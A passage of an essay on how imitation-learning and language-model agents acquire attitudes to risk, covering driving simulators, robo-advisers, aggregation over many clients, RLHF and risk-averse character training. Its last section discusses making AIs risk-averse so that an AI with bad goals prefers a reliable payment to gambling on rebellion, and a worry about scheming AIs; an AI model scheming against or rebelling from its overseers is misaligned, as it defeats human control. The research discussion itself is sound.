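The penalties do not recover anyone's attitude to risk. The paper says that their relative sizes express the designer's preferences, and it sets $R$ by trying values up to 5,000 and keeping the best, not by asking drivers how many hard stops they would accept to avoid one crash. If the penalty applies at every step, as the formula suggests, then one second of hard braking at ten steps per second incurs the same penalty as five collisions that last one step each. The paper's theory also implies that the imitator can't reproduce behaviour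 that the rule forbids, even if the human drivers do it, so it would not copy a careful driver's hard braking when a child runs into the road.

All the cars also share one policy, which averages over different drivers. This is a limitation noted in the paper. A developer who wants smooth simulated traffic may not mind, but passengers would if they expect the car to drive as they do.

A driver model's rare behavior matters most when developers use the model to test other cars. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a collection of GAIL drivers to represent normal traffic, then searches for the rare combinations that lead to crashes, which random simulation would almost never produce. But the estimated crash probability still depends on how often the GAIL drivers behave dangerously. If they tailgate half as often as people do, the estimate will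 be wrong, and a more efficient search won't correct it.

Some recent methods, such as *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, also leave the tolerated risk to the designer. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, get closer to learning human caution, though for robots that move objects on a table. They recorded seven short videos of a person moving things safely past other things, and measured the distances she kept. Their score for holding one object at distance $d$ from another is

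$$v(d)=P(\text{distance}<d\mid\text{safe})\;P(\text{safe}),$$

where the first factor comes from the videos and the second from a language model's general knowledge of how dangerous the two objects are together. If the person held a cup of water within 20 centimetres of a laptop only 5 per cent of the time, and the language model gives the pair a 40 per cent chance of being safe, the score at that distance is 0.02. A robot can use such scores to give the laptop a wide berth without ever having seen a spill.

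As in the driving game, the method infers caution from how much room people leave. However, the inferred attitude partly reflects the language model, and the method assumes that distances would not depend on the objects if safety didn't matter. This is roughly true on a table where a robot can put things anywhere. But on a crowded motorway, a driver may follow closely because another car would fill any larger gap, and a clone that mistook her spacing for boldness would misjudge how she drives on an empty road.

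## Should an imitator copy the expert's risk attitude?

An imitator could aim to match the expert's risk, to be at least as safe as she is, or to serve the risk attitude of the client, the person for whom it acts. Research on imitation often runs these aims together. That does no harm if the expert and the client are the same person and her recorded choices reflect what she wants, because an exact copy then satisfies all three. Otherwise the aims can conflict. Suppose an imitator must choose between a sure 50 euros and an even chance of 150 or nothing, for a client with no other money:

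| Expert | Client | Match the expert | Be at least as safe | Serve the client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| takes the gamble | prefers the sure 50 | gamble | either | sure 50 |
| takes the sure 50 | prefers the gamble | sure 50 | sure 50 | gamble |

RS-BC is designed to match the expert, while RS-GAIL's constraint only requires the imitator's tail risk to be no worse than the expert's. Robo-advisers are designed to serve the client.

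### Matching the expert

The main reason to match a person's risk attitude is that she is entitled to make her own trade-offs. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine a cautious saver whose adviser secretly stakes her pension on a very risky bet and wins. She has lost nothing if caution is only her way of getting money, but if she also minds the risk itself, the adviser has wronged her even though she is richer. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in her name has another reason to match her risk attitude, because other people will take its choices as hers.

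These arguments support matching the client. An expert who merely supplied the recordings has no claim on how much risk a stranger takes.

Even when the two are the same person, some of her choices may look like mistakes. In a famous pair of questions by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. With $U(0)=0$, and sums in millions, the two preferences require

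$$0.11\,U(1)>0.10\,U(5)\quad\text{and}\quad 0.10\,U(5)>0.11\,U(1).$$

No utility function satisfies both preferences. But some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, defend theories on which both are rational, so a designer who "corrected" one of them would be taking sides in an ongoing dispute.

People's short-term and long-term risk attitudes can also conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from Charles Schwab in which $10,000 invested in 1970 grows to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. A saver who is cautious about each investment may regret having less money when she retires. But the aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the conservative one, and she might have sold it at the bottom.

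A more serious problem is that experts choose risks according to what they themselves stand to gain or lose. Suppose a trader receives 20 per cent of any gain and bears no losses. A sure gain of 50 pays her 10. An even chance of gaining 150 or losing 100 pays her 15 on average, so she takes it if she is risk-neutral, although it cuts the fund's average gain from 50 to 25. A perfect imitator would take such gambles too, even though it receives no bonus. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a related mismatch, in which an AI agent and the human it works for are exposed differently to failure.

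### Being at least as safe

Someone who makes risky decisions for others has a duty of care towards them. Buchak concludes that we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk unless we know the person's own. Her example is a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of her car are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive anyway, but she can stop to fix the belts without it, even if this makes them late and they would all have preferred to go without. RAIL is more cautious still, since it lowers tail risk whatever the expert prefers.

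Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that missing a gain can harm a client as much as suffering a loss, and that treating losses as worse already assumes risk aversion. The gamble from the table supports them, because too much caution costs more there than too little. A square-root client who gets the gamble instead of the sure 50 loses the equivalent of 12.5 euros, while a risk-neutral client who gets the sure 50 instead of the gamble loses 25.

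Safety also has more than one dimension. A self-driving car that is extremely averse to arriving late may drive 30 miles an hour over the limit, but where traffic flows well above the limit, a car that keeps to it can also be a hazard. As Thoma points out in LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), a designer of many cars can ask which driving styles are safest together, whereas a single driver must take other drivers' styles as given. The instruction to be "at least as safe as the expert" is therefore clear only after somebody has decided which harms count, who bears them and how far into the tail of outcomes to look.

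### Serving the client

Serving the client avoids the problem of the expert's private stakes, but it requires knowing what the client wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that people's choices between hypothetical lotteries predict their real behaviour poorly and vary with how they are asked. They trust records of real behaviour and broad self-descriptions more. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, answers to a simple question about willingness to take risks predicted behaviour in experiments with real money fairly well. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest that matching users to preset risk classes may work better than learning each user's attitude from her choices.

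This challenges the whole project of inferring risk attitudes, but not decisively. Asking a person about her risk attitude has its own problems, because standard investment questionnaires often give different results for the same person. A class such as "moderate" also cannot represent how her caution changes with her circumstances. The investor with a floor of 80 would be in the same class at a wealth of 100 and at 81.

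A system should also follow a client's wishes only within limits when other people share the risk. Few people would want a self-driving car to copy a reckless owner. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe several options, from full deference to the user, through deference with guardrails, to a short menu of fixed attitudes with published track records. A menu matches each user's attitude less accurately, but users can see what they are choosing.

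### One choice, ten thousand times

Suppose 10,000 clients each face the same choice and one operator runs the imitator for all of them. If the gambles are independent, gambling every time yields an average total of $10{,}000\times75=750{,}000$ euros, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times75=7{,}500$ euros. Playing safe yields exactly 500,000 euros. Gambling does worse only if at most 3,333 of the gambles succeed, which has a probability of less than one in $10^{241}$. Almost any operator who cares about the total would gamble each time, even if every client would prefer the certain 50 euros.

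Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether a machine acts for its individual user or for the designer or regulator who controls many machines at once. She calls this the moral proxy problem. In one of her examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer who sets the policy for 100 independent emergencies of this kind can expect to save 150 people by taking the chance each time. The risk of saving fewer than 100, the number the safe policy guarantees, is less than 0.5 per cent. Thoma concludes that machines acting for individuals should sometimes be risk-averse, while those acting for designers should be risk-neutral in each choice.

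Her conclusion does not hold for every utility function. With exponential utility and $\lambda=0.01$, one gamble is worth about 49.2 euros. The values of independent gambles add under this utility, so 10,000 of them are worth about 492,000 euros. The operator still refuses them, which is strange because accepting would almost certainly bring in 250,000 euros more.

#### When outcomes are correlated

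The operator's comfort depends on independence. If every pair of gambles has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total from $n$ gambles is

$$n\sigma^2\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big),$$

where $\sigma=75$. For a simple case, suppose that with probability $\rho$ a single coin toss decides all 10,000 gambles, and that otherwise each has its own toss.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the total | Chance of less than 500,000 |
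|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 | practically none |
| 0.01 | about 75,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | about 237,000 | 5% |
| 1 | 750,000 | 50% |

The average stays at 750,000 in every row, but with a correlation of 0.1 the operator has a one-in-20 chance of ending with nothing, and adding more clients does not reduce that chance. An operator with square-root utility and no other money would still gamble at that correlation, and would stop only at about 0.63. An operator who cannot survive a total loss would stop at a much lower correlation.

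Copies of one program are likely to have correlated outcomes, because they read the same data and make the same mistakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to flash crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading. A shared error in the estimated odds also correlates outcomes, and it doesn't average out over many cases as bad luck does. In Thoma's second example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 per cent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, changing lanes leads to 200 expected deaths instead of 300. But if the cars' shared software underestimates the danger of changing lanes and the true chance is 0.2 per cent, changing lanes leads to 400 expected deaths.

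#### Whose distribution counts?

The aggregate argument is most convincing when the person who bears the risk also receives the total. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people who would refuse a single 50-50 bet to win $1,000 or lose $750 would accept 100 of them. Together those bets gain $12,500 on average, with about a 7 per cent chance of an overall loss. A client who makes the same kind of choice every week could reasonably want her imitator to judge those choices by their combined result.

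With 10,000 separate clients, about 5,000 leave with nothing, and the others' winnings do not compensate them. If each client keeps her own result, her own distribution of outcomes should count, and a client who prefers the sure 50 can fairly object to an operator that gambles with her money. The conflict disappears if the operator can pool the results. It could take all the gambles, pay every client a sure 60 and keep about 150,000, which leaves everyone better off. This arrangement is insurance, and it fails when outcomes are correlated. In the case with a correlation of 0.1, the operator has a 5 per cent chance of owing 600,000 euros and having no money to pay it.

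Gains and losses of life cannot be pooled the way money can. Thoma accepts that each answer to her problem has drawbacks. Acting for individuals almost certainly means more deaths overall, and acting for the designer gives companies or governments control over choices that people used to make themselves. Her argument also applies directly to imitation. A human rescue coordinator may face such a choice once in a career, but a program trained on the coordinator's decisions will repeat them in situations whose combined effect the coordinator never had to consider.

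### Learning from human comparisons

Many AI systems learn from people's judgements as well as their actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs or trajectories, and a program fits a reward $r$ so that the probability of preferring $\tau$ to $\tau'$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an increasing function. Training then usually maximises the *average* of this reward. The average therefore returns as the target, although the data are different.

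Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call an agent risk-aligned if it follows its user's risk preference. They identify two obstacles to this. The comparisons the agent learns from may contain no information about risk, and the learning algorithm does not account for it. The desk game illustrates the first obstacle. Cautious and bold players alike prefer a finished run that earned 150 euros to one that earned 50. Only a question about the gamble itself, asked before the result is known, would distinguish them. How often people hesitate between two sums might make the learned reward a nonlinear function of money, but that function need not match the one by which they judge gambles.

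Recent methods deal with the second obstacle by replacing the average. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, learn a reward from comparisons and then maximise CVaR, using a running total in the state. They also allow an adversary to flip some of the answers. In their bound on the learner's total shortfall, the part due to flipped answers grows with $1/\alpha$ and the part due to ordinary uncertainty with $1/\sqrt\alpha$. Moving from the average to the worst 5 per cent of runs multiplies the first part by 20 and the second by about 4.5. The designer sets $\alpha$ without input from the people whose comparisons train the system.

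Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, study a version of RLHF in which a language model tries to produce answers that people prefer to a rival's. Suppose one answer has a 60 per cent chance of winning against every rival answer, and another always beats 60 per cent of them and always loses to the rest. Both win 60 per cent of the time on average, but against the least favourable 40 per cent of rivals, the first still wins 60 per cent of the time and the second never wins. They optimise a risk measure that distinguishes the two, and report better results on safety with no statistically significant drop in the overall win rate. This makes the model more dependable, but the risk concerns which answers people will like, so we can infer little from it about how much risk a user would want the model to take with her savings.

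Wang, Li and Chen (2025) come closer to serving a client in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, where they propose to survey the person or company that will use a language model, fit a utility function to the answers, and train the model on lottery choices that this function generates. On small open models, training changed risk attitudes more reliably than instructions did. The method still depends on the survey, which uses the kind of hypothetical choice that Clatterbuck and colleagues distrust.

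A client who tests a model before relying on it may also misjudge its risk attitude, because models can become more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of expected value that models give up to avoid risk. Between stakes of $10 and $10 million, this share rose from about 5 per cent to about 15 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and from zero to about 8 per cent for GPT 5.6 Sol. A risk-neutral fund manager who tested GPT 5.6 Sol with a small sum would find that it shared her attitude, but it would be more cautious with her whole portfolio.

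### An attitude chosen for the AI itself

Some researchers want to give AI systems a risk attitude that comes from neither an expert nor a client. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill propose making AIs risk-averse about resources of their own, and they recommend exponential utility. An AI with bad goals might then accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion.

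Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four language models towards this target with $\lambda=0.01$ per dollar, using a written description of a cautious but not timid character. On two of the models, the best character-trained version made the intended choice in 90 and 95 per cent of cases when the decision format changed, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on worked examples. On the other two, training on examples worked as well or better, and one of the character-trained models became too cautious. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

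The caution carried over only weakly to decisions about another user's money. This partial separation is welcome in an agent that should be careful with its own resources but follow its client's risk attitude when handling the client's, though a designer could not yet rely on it. On the AI's own choices, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* worries that general caution might make a scheming AI avoid deals with humans too.
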